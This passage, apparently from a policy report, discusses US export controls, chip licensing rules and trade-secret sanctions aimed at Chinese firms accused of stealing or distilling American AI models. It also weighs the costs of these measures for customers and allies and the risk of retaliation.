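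Any future controls would burden customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company might have to find every internal tool that sends requests to a controlled model and keep foreign employees from using it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access in June without warning or compensation. They think few countries could respond by training their own frontier models, because the cost at least doubles each year and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power. Their advice includes keeping open-weight models in reserve. The best of those are mostly Chinese, so frequent controls on American models could send customers to the companies that the government accuses of copying those American models.

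The Commerce Department has also tightened its chip controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. This could limit both what a thief does with a stolen model and what an imitator can train. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. That delay would be far longer than any that anyone has attributed to the defences against distillation, but the rule also restricts Chinese companies that have copied nothing.

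### Sanctions

Sanctions can reach thieves and their backers in countries where American courts can't collect damages. Since 2023, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act has required the government to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026).

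In October it used the act against five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. They were the start-up investor MiraclePlus, three of its funds and affiliates, and Ding's own company. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing objected strongly. The sanctions won't compensate Google, but they may make investors more careful about founders who promise to rebuild a former employer's technology.

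It is less clear whether this act covers distillation, because no court has decided whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Just Security therefore proposes three steps under other laws. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then bar American cloud companies from selling the three companies computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the people who ran the campaigns. If the three companies still didn't stop, it would freeze their assets too. CNAS would start with the resellers of fraudulent accounts. One reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses, so bans alone evidently don't put it out of business.

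The government has not taken the first step against the three developers. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reports that in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found no company listed over distillation as of mid-October 2026.

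A listing might not achieve much by itself. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, and has kept releasing competitive models. Just Security concedes that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks and can use chips in other countries, though the November rule now restricts their use of chips abroad. CNAS adds that a listing may not stop American companies from answering a listed company's questions, and wants Congress to pass another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to close that gap.

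Stronger sanctions would risk retaliation. American AI companies sell little in China, so Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals rather than target those companies' sales. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. Sanctions meant to protect AI companies' models could therefore cause carmakers and arms manufacturers to lose money.
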